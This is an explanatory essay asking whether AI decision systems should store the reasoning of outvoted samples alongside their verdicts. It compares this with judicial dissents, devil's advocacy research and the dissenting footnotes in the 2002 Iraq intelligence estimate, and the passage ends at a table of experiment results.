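# Should AI decision systems record minority reasoning alongside their verdicts?

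## What would it mean for an AI system to record minority reasoning?

An AI decision system is one whose output settles or strongly shapes a consequential decision about a person or an organisation, such as whether a claimant receives a benefit, whether a patient sees a specialist, or who wins a contract dispute. Many of these systems now run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large bodies of text to produce text of their own. When one of these models is given the same hard question several times, its answers often differ, and each comes with a page of argument. The operator usually keeps the most common answer and discards the rest, including the minority reasoning, which is the reasoning of the runs or models whose answer lost the vote. Recording minority reasoning means storing it alongside the verdict, the single answer the system gives as its decision or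 recommendation, much as some courts publish a dissenting judge's opinion with the judgment.

### From many runs to one verdict

The operator gives a language model the rules, the case documents and an instruction, all as text. The instruction might be to decide whether the claimant qualifies and to explain why. The model then produces its reply a word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible continuation, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Early draws can affect the outcome because the rest of the reply may build on them. A reply that opens with a medical assessor's findings may reach a different conclusion from one that opens with a letter from the claimant's physiotherapist. One complete run, including its reasoning and answer, is called a sample.

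When an AI system draws a single sample, that sample is its verdict, and nobody learns what a second run would have produced. If the system draws many samples, it needs a way to reduce them to one answer. The simplest way is to count, as in self-consistency, where the operator draws many samples from one model and returns the most frequent answer. Another is to give the competing answers to another model, which writes a single reply from them.

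In an invented case, a woman with chronic back pain claims a disability benefit, and the rule (also invented) grants it to anyone who cannot reliably walk 200 metres. Her file contains an assessor's report that she walked the distance on the day of the examination, and a letter from her physiotherapist. The benefits office runs the file through one model 20 times. Fourteen samples refuse the claim and six grant it, so the verdict is refusal, with a vote margin (votes for the winning answer minus votes for the losing one) of 8. The reasoning in the six is that walking the distance once does not show that she can do it reliably, which is the rule's test. It is based on the physiotherapist's letter, according to which she has to lie down for several hours after such a walk and cannot repeat it that day.

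Suppose the model's true rate of granting on this file is 6 in 20. A system that drew one sample would then grant the benefit three times in ten, while a vote among 20 samples would refuse it about 95 times in 100. Voting makes the verdict steadier, which helps an office that wants to treat like cases alike. But a claimant whose samples split 14 to 6 may get the same letter as one whose samples split 20 to 0. The 70% share for refusal estimates how often this model, given this file and this instruction, arrives at refusal, not how likely refusal is to be correct.

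### Where contrary reasoning comes from

The six samples in the benefit claim are one source of contrary reasoning. The same model produced all 20 samples under the same instruction, which didn't ask for opposing arguments. If the model had refused the claim every time, there would have been no contrary reasoning to record.

A second source is a panel of several different models, or differently trained ones, that answer the same question. Their disagreement may come from what they learned, so it may be more informative about the question than chance variation within one model. But a panel is usually small, and a model that answers once contributes only one sample. If two models refuse the benefit and one grants it, the split could reflect a lasting difference between them or a chance answer from the third. The office would have to run each model several times to tell.

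The office could also commission a counter-case, which is an argument against the verdict that a model writes because it is instructed to, whether or not any sample disagreed. For the benefit claim, that would mean a 21st run with the instruction to make the best case for granting. Even a system that draws only one sample could produce a counter-case with one more run. The argument may be good or bad, but the model would write one even after a vote of 20 to 0, so the existence of a counter-case is no evidence that the verdict was in doubt.

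Published research on AI-supported decisions uses models more often to generate counterarguments than to raise minority opinions. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which a language model supports a human decision, and sorted the uses into 17 roles. Eight papers used a model for "counterargument", which means presenting the next best alternative, usually to a decision someone has already registered. Only two used one for "minority opinion", which means giving weight to a view that a group has overlooked, even one that may turn out to be fringe or wrong. In both, the minority were people. One system let a group member confide an unpopular opinion to a chatbot, which then presented it to the others as its own. None of the 17 roles is to keep a record of a model's own outvoted answers. The review doesn't cover fully automated systems,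 but it does cover those with a human in the loop, who might find a minority record useful.

The same review gives a reason to be careful with a commissioned counter-case. Chappidi and colleagues also gave OpenAI models 100 radiology reports, half of them from patients with a blood clot in the lung, with prompts written for different roles. They concluded that the choice of role can influence both the output and the decision that follows. An instruction to argue the other side also assigns a role, and the benefits office would choose the wording of that instruction.

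Minority reasoning can be stored only if it exists as text, and some decision systems produce none. Perplexity, an AI search company, sells two models that developers use for classifying, routing or scoring without generated prose, according to EconoTimes' *Perplexity Sets Input Fees for Two Decision Models at $0.01 and $0.02*. An office that used such a model could store the scores but would have no losing argument to store with them. Even when a model does write out its reasoning, the text may be a poor guide to how it reached the answer. The degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer is called faithfulness. Of the papers that Chappidi and colleagues reviewed, 19 include models that explain their own predictions, and they note that many papers on such explanations did not examine faithfulness.

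### Storing a dissent and showing it

Recording minority reasoning means storing it, which is separate from disclosing it to a particular reader at a particular time. The benefits office could store the six samples and open them only if the claimant appeals. It could also show a caseworker the case for granting, then delete it once the file closes. Storage costs little, but it creates another set of documents full of medical detail that the office must protect. Disclosure takes up the reader's time and may change what the reader does, for better or worse.

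There are three possible readers, and they want different things from the same six samples:

- The overseer at the moment of decision. An overseer is a human who can accept, change or reject a verdict; here it is the caseworker who must approve the refusal before the letter goes out. The caseworker may have only minutes, and needs to know whether the physiotherapist's letter deserves a second look.
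- The person affected. The claimant reads the refusal after the event. She wants to know whether an appeal is worth the trouble and which point to press.
- A later auditor or appeal body. A tribunal would read the samples for this one claim. An auditor might read the records of thousands of claims to find out where the system's answers tend to split.

Later reviewers already face a version of this problem. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award because of overreliance on AI. The article asks how anyone could detect such overreliance without glaring faults such as invented citations. A reviewer who had the AI's output, including its discarded answers, could at least compare the award with it. This is an argument for recording that material even if neither the arbitrator nor the parties saw any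 of it at the time.

### Current practice in two products

The American Arbitration Association, a US non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It began with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. Its training material included more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Both parties must agree to use the AI arbitrator.

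The parties file their claims and evidence, the AI summarises them, and the parties check and comment on the summaries. The AI then analyses the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can respond to the analysis. Next, the AI drafts one proposed award with citations to the record, as the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out. The arbitrator revises the draft, issues the final award and is responsible for catching the AI's mistakes. The parties see the final award but never the issue analysis or the draft, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. A losing party therefore cannot find out from the process whether the draft was in its favour.

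None of this shows whether there is any dissent within the system itself. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the tool as "a multi-agent architecture", which means that several AI components share the work, but they need not produce rival answers. Neither of the Association's two sets of frequently asked questions mentions internal disagreement, so they don't show whether the system stores dissent or discards it.

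Since its launch, the product has begun taking commercial as well as construction cases, though only for monetary claims, and it does not offer binding arbitration in California. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July 2026 mention an option for arbitrators to edit and regenerate the issue analysis, and a fix that stops them from moving on to the sums awarded before they have given the required feedback on the key issues. When an arbitrator regenerates an analysis, the replaced version is a contrary view of a sort, but the notes do not state whether the platform keeps it. According to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the tool had yet to issue an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides must consent to its use.

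Perplexity took the opposite approach with Model Council, launched in February 2026, which sends one question at the same time to three models from different companies, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 at launch. Another model then compares the replies and writes a single answer showing where they agree and differ, according to AiNews' *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*. This is meant to help users move faster when the models agree and look further when they differ. Microsoft's Copilot assistant has a feature of the same name that can generate several research reports on one query. It is available only to customers in an early-access programme, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*.

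Model Council is a research tool, and it becomes part of a decision system only when someone acts on its answer. AiNews lists investments, major purchases and career moves among the intended uses. In those cases the user is both the overseer and the person affected, so there is little question of whom to tell about a disagreement. A benefits office has to decide separately what to tell the caseworker and what to tell the claimant. The model that writes Model Council's combined answer also resolves discrepancies "where possible" before the user reads it, which affects which disagreements the user learns about. If a panel of this kind had considered the disability claim, the combined answer might have set out the argument about reliable walking in full, or it might have treated it as a discrepancy already resolved in favour of the assessor's report.

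### Reasons on either side

The main reason to keep minority reasoning is that the verdict may be wrong and the losing argument right. A caseworker who reads that argument might catch the error in time, and a claimant or tribunal who reads it later would have a specific point to test. But much of the dissent may be noise from random draws, and a plausible case for the wrong answer can mislead as easily as a good one can help. Overseers who see an objection on every file may start rejecting correct verdicts (underreliance), or stop reading the objections and keep following wrong verdicts (overreliance). An empty record can also mislead, because samples and models can make the same mistake. Such correlated errors make unanimous agreement, even a vote of 20 to 0, weaker evidence than it looks.

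## What do published dissents do for courts?

A court with several judges has much the same problem as the benefits office with its 20 samples. The judges vote, and the court needs a rule about the reasoning of those who were outvoted. Courts have adopted very different rules, and researchers have studied some of their effects on judges and the public.

### From separate opinions to one voice

The early US Supreme Court followed an English custom in which each judge gave a separate opinion. *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (Salamone, 2014) recounts that John Marshall, who became chief justice in 1801, replaced these with a single, usually unanimous opinion of the Court to strengthen it as an institution. According to the book reviewer O'Donnell, Marshall revised his drafts at colleagues' request and filed only seven dissents in 34 years. Dissent stayed unusual until 1941. William O.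 Douglas, a justice from 1939 to 1975, wrote 486 dissents. American judges now sign their separate opinions, which may be dissents or concurrences (opinions that accept the result for different reasons).

European courts differ on whether they publish dissents. According to Bentsen's *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* (2019), Norway's Supreme Court has published its judges' individual opinions since 1863, after resisting the idea for more than four decades out of concern for its reputation. Judges at Germany's Federal Constitutional Court have been allowed to publish signed dissents since 1970. The Czech Constitutional Court also allows dissents, but outvoted judges don't have to write one, and the court keeps its votes secret. Judges at the EU Court of Justice must keep their deliberations secret, so the court issues a single judgment without dissents. Dutch courts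 and the Italian Constitutional Court do the same.

Italy's ordinary courts fall in between. In the terms used for the benefits office, they record a dissent but do not disclose it. Under the code of criminal procedure, a judge who disagrees with the panel's decision can ask for a short note of the disagreement and the reasons for it. The presiding judge keeps the note in a sealed envelope at the court registry. The note can protect the dissenter if someone later sues the judges over the decision.

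### What a dissent can achieve

A dissent can make the majority answer an objection. In 1996 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Virginia Military Institute, a state college, could not continue to exclude women. Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the majority opinion, and Antonin Scalia was the only dissenter. Scalia gave her a near-final draft of his dissent before he was ready to send it to the other justices, so that she would have as long as possible to respond. She told the Academy of Achievement that she spent a whole weekend thinking about how to answer it. In *The Role of Dissenting Opinions* (2010), Ginsburg wrote that nothing does more than an impressive dissent to make the justice writing for the majority refine and clarify the first draft.

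A draft dissent sometimes changes the result. Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general, argues in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court dissents’ role in shaping our laws* that the most successful dissents are probably the ones outsiders never see, because they win over enough colleagues to become the majority opinion. Both effects depend on timing. Ginsburg received Scalia's objections while she could still rewrite her opinion, and she knew readers would see his dissent beside it.

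A dissent can also show the losing party what to argue on appeal. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the structure of a board that regulates company auditors. The dissenting judge, Brett Kavanaugh, objected that the president could not hold the board to account. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission could remove the board's members, and only for good cause, while the president could remove the commissioners only for good cause. The challengers took that argument to the Supreme Court, which accepted it by five votes to four in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) and quoted Kavanaugh's dissent. In Canadian criminal cases, a dissent can also create a right to appeal. A person whose conviction an appeal court has upheld can appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada without permission only on a question of law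 on which an appeal judge dissented.

A published dissent can take decades to have an effect. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court allowed Louisiana to require separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. John Marshall Harlan dissented alone, arguing that the Constitution does not let a state sort its citizens by race. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Court held racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional. The *Brown* opinion did not rest on Harlan's wording, so it is hard to say how much his dissent contributed, but lawyers had been able to read and use his argument for 58 years. Charles Evans Hughes, a chief justice in the 1930s, called a dissent an appeal "to the intelligence of a future day", as quoted in a review of Melvin Urofsky's history *Dissent and the Supreme Court*.

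These cases are famous partly because they are exceptional. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) found that judges in the US federal appeals courts and the Supreme Court rarely cite dissents from either level. In *The Value of Dissent* (2024), Bumatay, a US federal judge with more than 50 dissents, asks whether writing separately so often helps to shape the law or adds to the country's divisions.

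### What it costs the judges

Epstein and colleagues treat a judge as someone who weighs the benefits of a dissent against its drawbacks. A dissent may influence the law or improve the judge's reputation, but it takes work to write and makes work for colleagues, who may resent the criticism and be slower to join the dissenter's opinions in later cases. As a result, a judge sometimes disagrees but votes with the majority anyway, which they call "dissent aversion." Their data fit this account, since appeals judges dissent less often where caseloads are heavier and in smaller courts, where the same judges have to sit together more often. Majority opinions are longer when there is a dissent, as one would expect if the majority is answering it, though a hard case could explain both.

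*Disagreement on a Bench* (Paulík and Vartazaryan, 2024) examined how workload affected separate opinions in 4,608 Czech Constitutional Court decisions from roughly 2003 to 2022. The study recorded whether each judge in each case attached a separate opinion and how many unfinished cases that judge was responsible for on the day. It compared each judge with the same judge at other times, and allowed for the year, the make-up of the panel, and how complex and controversial the case was. Each extra unfinished case lowered the odds of a separate opinion by 0.34%. Judges had 108 unfinished cases on average, with a standard deviation of 54. A judge with 54 more than usual would have about 17% lower odds of writing separately. The separate opinions include concurrences, because older decisions don't always distinguish them from dissents.

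A decision published without a dissent may not have been unanimous. Three-judge panels of the Czech court published a separate opinion in 4.3% of their decisions on the merits, compared with 39.4% when all the judges sat together. Some of that gap reflects harder cases going to the full court. But because the votes are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a panel agreed or an outvoted judge was too busy to write a dissent.

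The evidence that dissents strain relations among judges is weaker. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (2015) recounts that the D.C. Circuit had two frequent dissenters and a reputation for being contentious, and that newspaper gossip columns reported bad blood among its judges. A new chief judge, Harry Edwards, then made it a priority to restore good relations. But the dissents may have caused the ill feeling or resulted from it. Paulík and Vartazaryan tested whether judges on the Czech panels hold back dissents to keep the peace. If they do, they should dissent more as the date approaches when their panel's membership changes. The study found no such pattern.

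Signed opinions also let outsiders blame individual judges. Salamone notes that Thomas Jefferson, a political opponent of Marshall's, wanted the separate opinions back so that Congress could keep watch on individual judges. The danger is greatest when judges need someone's approval to stay in office. Judges at the EU Court of Justice serve six-year terms that governments can renew, and a government that knew how its own nominee had voted could hold it against her. Germany addressed this problem when it introduced published dissents, because the same reform limited constitutional judges to a single 12-year term.

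The drawback judges mention most is that dissents weaken the court's authority. Learned Hand, an American appeals judge, wrote in 1958 that disunity "cancels the impact of monolithic solidarity" on which a court's authority depends. One of the Czech judges takes a similar view of separate opinions. Hughes accepted that dissents weaken a judgment, but thought it was worse to hide strong disagreement behind unanimity. Earl Warren, the chief justice in *Brown*, worked hard to get a unanimous opinion from justices who had at first been deeply divided, because he feared that a split would increase public resistance to desegregation. According to Sunstein (2024), Chief Justice John Roberts called for more unanimity and fewer separate opinions in 2006, also out of concern for the Court's legitimacy.

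### Does a divided vote make a ruling harder to accept?

Warren's fear depends on people taking unanimity as a sign that the law is clear and the judges neutral. Research on procedural justice suggests that a split could have the opposite effect from the one he feared. People judge a decision partly by whether the process was fair, and those who lose have the most reason to care about that. A dissent may show them that someone on the court listened to their side.

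Salamone tested the two ideas in survey experiments in the United States. His dissertation, *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent* (2011), gives the full results of an experiment with the same design as the one in the later article. A nationally representative sample of 600 people first gave their views on several issues. They then read one-sentence reports of three invented Supreme Court rulings about same-sex unions, whether employers may read messages on company phones, and whether people must try mediation or arbitration before suing over a contract. Salamone randomized which way each ruling went and whether the report described the vote as unanimous, eight to one, or five to four, or didn't mention it. Respondents said whether they agreed with the ruling and, if not, whether they accepted it as final.

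Bentsen ran a similar experiment in Norway in late 2016, with 1,085 members of a representative survey panel. The invented rulings were about residence permits for the children of illegal immigrants, messages on work phones, and mediation between neighbours. Respondents read that the court had decided unanimously, that it had decided by three votes to two, or nothing about the vote. They then rated how acceptable the decision was.

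The table gives the change in acceptance, in percentage points, compared with people who read nothing about the vote. The American figures cover only people who opposed the ruling beforehand, because the vote made no significant difference to acceptance among supporters. The Norwegian figures cover everyone. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Ruling | Unanimous | One dissent | Narrowest majority |
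|---|---|---|---|
| US: same-sex unions | +2 | −3 | +3 |
| US: messages on work phones | +9 | +14 | +14 |
| US: contract disputes | +17* | +18* | +9 |
| Norway: residence permits | +5 | not tested | +9* |
| Norway: messages on work phones | below +2 | not tested | +4 |
| Norway: neighbour disputes | +5 | not tested | +4 |

Salamone's main finding in favour of dissent appears only after he reweighted the respondents. Chance had left his groups uneven in some respects, so he made them more alike in traits such as ideology and support for the Court. This raised the 14-point gains on the phone ruling to about 30 points and made them statistically significant. He concluded that dissent can make opponents more willing to accept a ruling on a moderately contentious issue, while large majorities help on issues that few people feel strongly about. But each group had only 57 to 73 opponents of the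 phone ruling, and an effect that doubles after reweighting is fragile. Salamone also made 36 such comparisons across issues, groups and measures, of which about two would be significant by chance alone.

Bentsen's results match this only in part. Bentsen found an effect of dissent on the most contentious ruling, where Salamone had found none, but no significant effect on work phones, where Salamone had found his largest gains. The effect was also not confined to opponents of the ruling. The 9-point gain from dissent is measured against people who read nothing about the vote, so it does not show that a split court wins more acceptance than a unanimous one. Unanimity produced a 5-point gain on the same ruling, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Prior opinion mattered far more than either. Among Norwegians who read nothing about the vote, acceptance of the residence ruling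 was 53 points lower for its opponents than for its supporters.

Earlier American studies found different results. In 2005, Gibson and colleagues found that a party-line split among judges made little difference to whether people accepted a decision about disputed election ballots. In 2009, Zink and colleagues found that unanimity raised support for rulings on every issue they tested, though their subjects were politics students at one university and the experiment also varied whether the Court followed precedent. *No Shelter in Unanimity: The Limits of Consensus for Supreme Court Legitimacy*, published in June 2026, reports three new experiments on the question using real Supreme Court material.

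The experiments give courts little reason to fear great harm from reporting a split, and only weak grounds to expect a benefit. They are an even weaker guide for a benefits office. The respondents in Salamone's and Bentsen's studies were members of the public, not people whose own cases the court had decided. They read a vote count but no dissenting argument, so the experiments tested only the effect of disclosing the vote margin. Neither researcher asked whether the process seemed fair, so the procedural explanation is an inference from the pattern of acceptance. When Salamone repeated the experiment with federal appeals courts instead of the Supreme Court, the size of the majority had no significant effect. If the effect depends on a court being as well known as the Supreme Court, a letter about a disability claim is unlikely to produce it.

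### How far the comparison holds for AI

A judge who dissents has heard the arguments and signs her opinion. Lawyers can hold her to it in the next case, critics can attack her for it, and she normally still disagrees after the vote. Nobody holds the position in a model's minority sample, and the number of such samples varies by chance. In the disability claim, where the model grants the benefit three times in ten, another 20 runs would usually produce from two to ten samples in favour. If the office drew only three samples, all three would refuse about one time in three, and there would be no dissent to record.

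Of the things dissents do, preserving an argument is least affected by this difference, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. The point about reliable walking is as good in a discarded sample as in a signed opinion. But the dissents in *Plessy* and the auditors' case had an effect because lawyers and later judges read them. Nobody will read six samples in a closed benefits file unless the office arranges for someone to do so.

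Like a published dissent, the model's minority samples could help guide an appeal, but only in part. The claimant's adviser could take the point about reliability straight from the six samples, as the challengers took Kavanaugh's objection to the Supreme Court. But a two-to-one judgment would also encourage her because a qualified person who studied the case would have decided it her way. No such person is behind a 14-to-6 vote, so how much it should encourage her depends on whether the model is more likely to be wrong when its samples disagree.

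Recording an AI system's minority reasoning does not by itself force the majority to answer it. Ginsburg had Scalia's draft before she finished her opinion, whereas the 14 samples that refuse the claim are generated without access to the six that grant it. Storing the six after the vote cannot improve the reasons in the refusal letter. The office would have to add a step before the verdict, in which a model or the caseworker reads the six and explains why the physiotherapist's letter doesn't change the result. Even then, no one could object to a poor answer, as Scalia could have done. The office could assign another model to object, but it may not argue as a convinced opponent would.

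The drawbacks of recording dissent also differ for AI systems. Writing a dissent can add to a judge's backlog, offend her colleagues and endanger her reappointment. Samples don't raise these problems, and each already includes written reasoning by the time the office counts the votes. The effort of writing roughly filters judicial dissents, because a judge is more likely to write one when the disagreement matters to her. A system that stores every losing sample has no such filter, so whoever reads the file must separate serious objections from stray ones. The risk to authority remains, and could be greater than it is for a court. A litigant who learns of a dissent may conclude that a judge took her side seriously, while a claimant who learns that six runs out of 20 would have paid her may conclude that the office decided her claim by chance.

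## Does assigned opposition work as well as real disagreement?

A benefits office can ask a model to argue against its verdict even when no sample disagrees. Companies and intelligence agencies have long assigned their own staff to raise objections in this way. Psychologists and management researchers have compared assigned objections with open agreement and with real dissent, and their results are relevant to any argument a model is told to write.

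### How to commission an objection

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever she thinks of it. In the disability claim, a manager would give a colleague the draft refusal, the reasons for it and the full file. The colleague would look for the assumptions behind the refusal, for example that one successful walk shows the claimant can walk the distance reliably, and explain what is wrong with them. The caseworker who drafted the refusal would then have to answer her or change the draft, and the manager would decide whether the answer was good enough.

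A red-team memo is a written form of assigned opposition. People who did not work on the original analysis receive the same evidence and write the best case for a different conclusion. They may not be present when the decision-maker reads the memo, so the decision-maker can file it without replying unless the procedure requires an answer.

In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also propose a rival plan based on opposing assumptions, and the group debates both plans. Cosier, a management researcher, calls this the fundamental difference between the two methods, since a devil's advocate can attack a plan without proposing another. The distinction hardly matters for a benefit claim, because an argument against refusing the claim is nearly an argument for granting it. But in a dispute over how much a builder owes, a critic could show that the figure is wrong without knowing the right one.

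A language model needs very little instruction to act as an assigned opponent. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes a prompt for groups choosing among job applicants. The model must identify the group's current favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words, without inventing facts. It must do this even if the favourite is plainly the best applicant.

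### Assigned opposition against none

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan ran the classic comparison in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). Groups worked on a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry, or discussion until they reached consensus. In the devil's advocacy groups, some members wrote a recommendation and its assumptions, the others criticised both, and the writers revised them until everyone could accept the result. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision.

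Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, used new data to look for the reason. Groups that used either form of opposition did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. Opposition seems to have drawn out knowledge that some members already had.

Researchers disagree about whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy works better. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the reverse with 25 groups, although the devil's advocacy groups took longer to produce their plans. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers ran a simulated company. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term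 positioning than devil's advocacy or consensus, and its users were the most satisfied. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy worked better than giving people only an expert's recommendation. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later summarised past research as favouring both techniques over the expert's recommendation.

This is somewhat encouraging for an office that now hears no objections. But the 1986 groups had to revise their work until the critics accepted it, which is a much stronger requirement than attaching a counter-case to a file. Also, none of these experiments included a member who really disagreed.

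### Assigned opposition against real dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared assigned opposition with real disagreement in two experiments. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the set-up of one. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments attributed to three other people, which the researchers had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. The third either agreed as well or argued for a high sum. The argument for a high sum was presented as the person's true opinion in some sessions and as a response to the experimenter's request for a devil's advocate in others, but its wording was the same. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers coded them.

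In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of ways to support their original view. The authentic dissenter used the same wording, so the difference came from knowing that the advocate's role was assigned. Participants may have reacted this way because they did not know what the advocate really believed. To test this, the researchers compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. They also measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. The authentic dissenter did better than all three advocates, including the one known to believe her own argument.

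In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, whereas nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. A pretender cannot be persuaded and has nothing to lose if the group ignores her. A devil's advocate can also harden the group's first opinion, plausibly because members who have worked out replies to an objection come away with more reasons for that opinion and may feel that they have considered the other side. Nemeth adds that a real challenge to a unanimous majority frees people to think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong.

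Her experiments measured thoughts and solutions, so they do not show how often either kind of dissent corrects a wrong decision. They do suggest that the label on an AI system's counter-case could matter as much as the text. A caseworker might read the same paragraph about reliable walking under the heading "the system was told to argue the opposite" or "six of 20 runs reached this conclusion". If people treat models as they treat colleagues, the second heading would prompt more thought. They may not, because no one holds the opinion in either case.

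### A real dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme

People may not act on a dissent even when it is sincere. In September 2002, several US senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons (*The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*). Such an estimate is the joint judgment of the country's intelligence agencies. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, explained that an agency that still has a reservation at the end "takes a footnote" (White House, *Press Gaggle with Ari Fleischer and Dr. Condoleeza Rice*, 2003). The agencies finished the estimate in October, within weeks rather than the usual months (Los Angeles Times, *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*).

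Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Their main evidence was Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they believed were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Only the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disagreed with that judgment. It wrote that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons, and that the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. The Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts, also doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges but thought other evidence showed that the programme was under way.

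After the invasion in March 2003, investigators found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme since 1991 and that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's report. The bureau had been much closer to the truth than the majority, but it too had wrongly believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to maintain and acquire nuclear capabilities.

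The dissent was easy to find. The declassified *Key Judgments* (2002) refer to it in their first paragraph and give it two full paragraphs at the end. The bureau's view also appeared in the president's summary, according to the commission's *Case Study*. A separate dissent was much less prominent. On page 24 of the estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq was vigorously trying to obtain uranium ore. The bureau considered reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but that judgment appears on page 84, in an annex about aluminium tubes. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in *Niger Conclusions* that the drafters had put it there by accident, partly because they were rushed.

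President George W. Bush repeated the uranium claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003, citing the British government. That July, a reporter asked how he and Rice could have been unaware of the doubts. An official replied, "They did not read footnotes in a 90-page document," according to the White House's *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003). The CIA had also warned the White House in October 2002, when its director had the claim removed from a speech and the agency sent written reasons. Rice said in the White House's *Dr. Condoleezza Rice Interviewed by Jim Lehrer* (2003) that she did not remember seeing them.

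Officials handled the dissent on the nuclear programme as a whole differently. In the same interview, Rice argued that five of the six agencies had believed the programme was active, treating the bureau as outvoted. Nearly three weeks earlier, she had told reporters that the bureau did not dissent on this point, contrary to the text. The official at the July briefing read the bureau's view aloud, then stressed that it came from one agency of six and that the agencies had underestimated Iraq in 1991. These remarks date from after the invasion, so they don't prove that the White House weighed the dissent beforehand. But the commission found that the CIA did tell senior policymakers before the war that the agencies disagreed about the tubes. The CIA added that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi cover story, which gave those policymakers a reason to dismiss the objection.

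Few members of Congress read the whole estimate before voting on the Iraq war. No more than six senators read beyond its five-page summary, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Jackson's *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*. In The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators said they had read it, while the offices of 38 said they had not or could not recall. But if that summary was the Key Judgments, senators who finished it would have seen the nuclear dissent. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, read the full estimate and voted against the war. Jackson doubts that many votes would have changed if more members had read it, because even the State Department's sceptics thought Iraq was making some nuclear effort.

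The public, unclassified version omitted the bureau's view of the nuclear programme, as the Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed out. It stated only that "some believe" the tubes were for conventional weapons, without naming the Department of Energy, according to an article republished by the Global Policy Forum.

It is fair to say that the correct dissent in the uranium footnote failed because nobody read it, and the remedy is to print an objection beside the claim it disputes. But the nuclear dissent was in the summary, and senior officials could later recite it. They could still set the bureau's view aside without settling who was right about the tubes, because the vote was five to one and they remembered 1991. A caseworker who sees "14 to 6" at the top of a file could likewise set aside the physiotherapist's letter without settling whether it is right.

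### Language models as devil's advocates

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues had a language model play devil's advocate in groups that made decisions with recommendations from a separate AI model. It challenged either that model's recommendation or the group's majority opinion, and only some versions could hold a conversation. There was some evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups rely on the AI more appropriately, and participants generally did not find the work much more demanding. In a benefits office, a devil's advocate would therefore most naturally challenge the system's verdict rather than the caseworker's opinion. However, a caseworker usually decides alone, and experiments on individual overseers are a separate body of evidence.

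Groups in which one person has less power are a harder test. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 96 Korean participants to 24 online groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose a team leader in one task and a contractor in the other. Role instructions led the seniors to prefer the safe option and the junior the bold one, and the junior believed the seniors' evaluation would affect her pay.

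Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, a model posted its own counterargument after every eight turns, usually as a gentle question. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The researchers expected this to protect the junior, since the seniors did not know about the channel and could not tell which of the model's objections came from a person.

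The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Felt safe to disagree | Felt marginalised | Satisfied with the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.25 | 3.46 | 3.79 |
| AI counterarguments | 4.08 | 2.92 | 4.92 |
| AI counterarguments and relayed messages | 3.17 | 4.42 | 2.92 |

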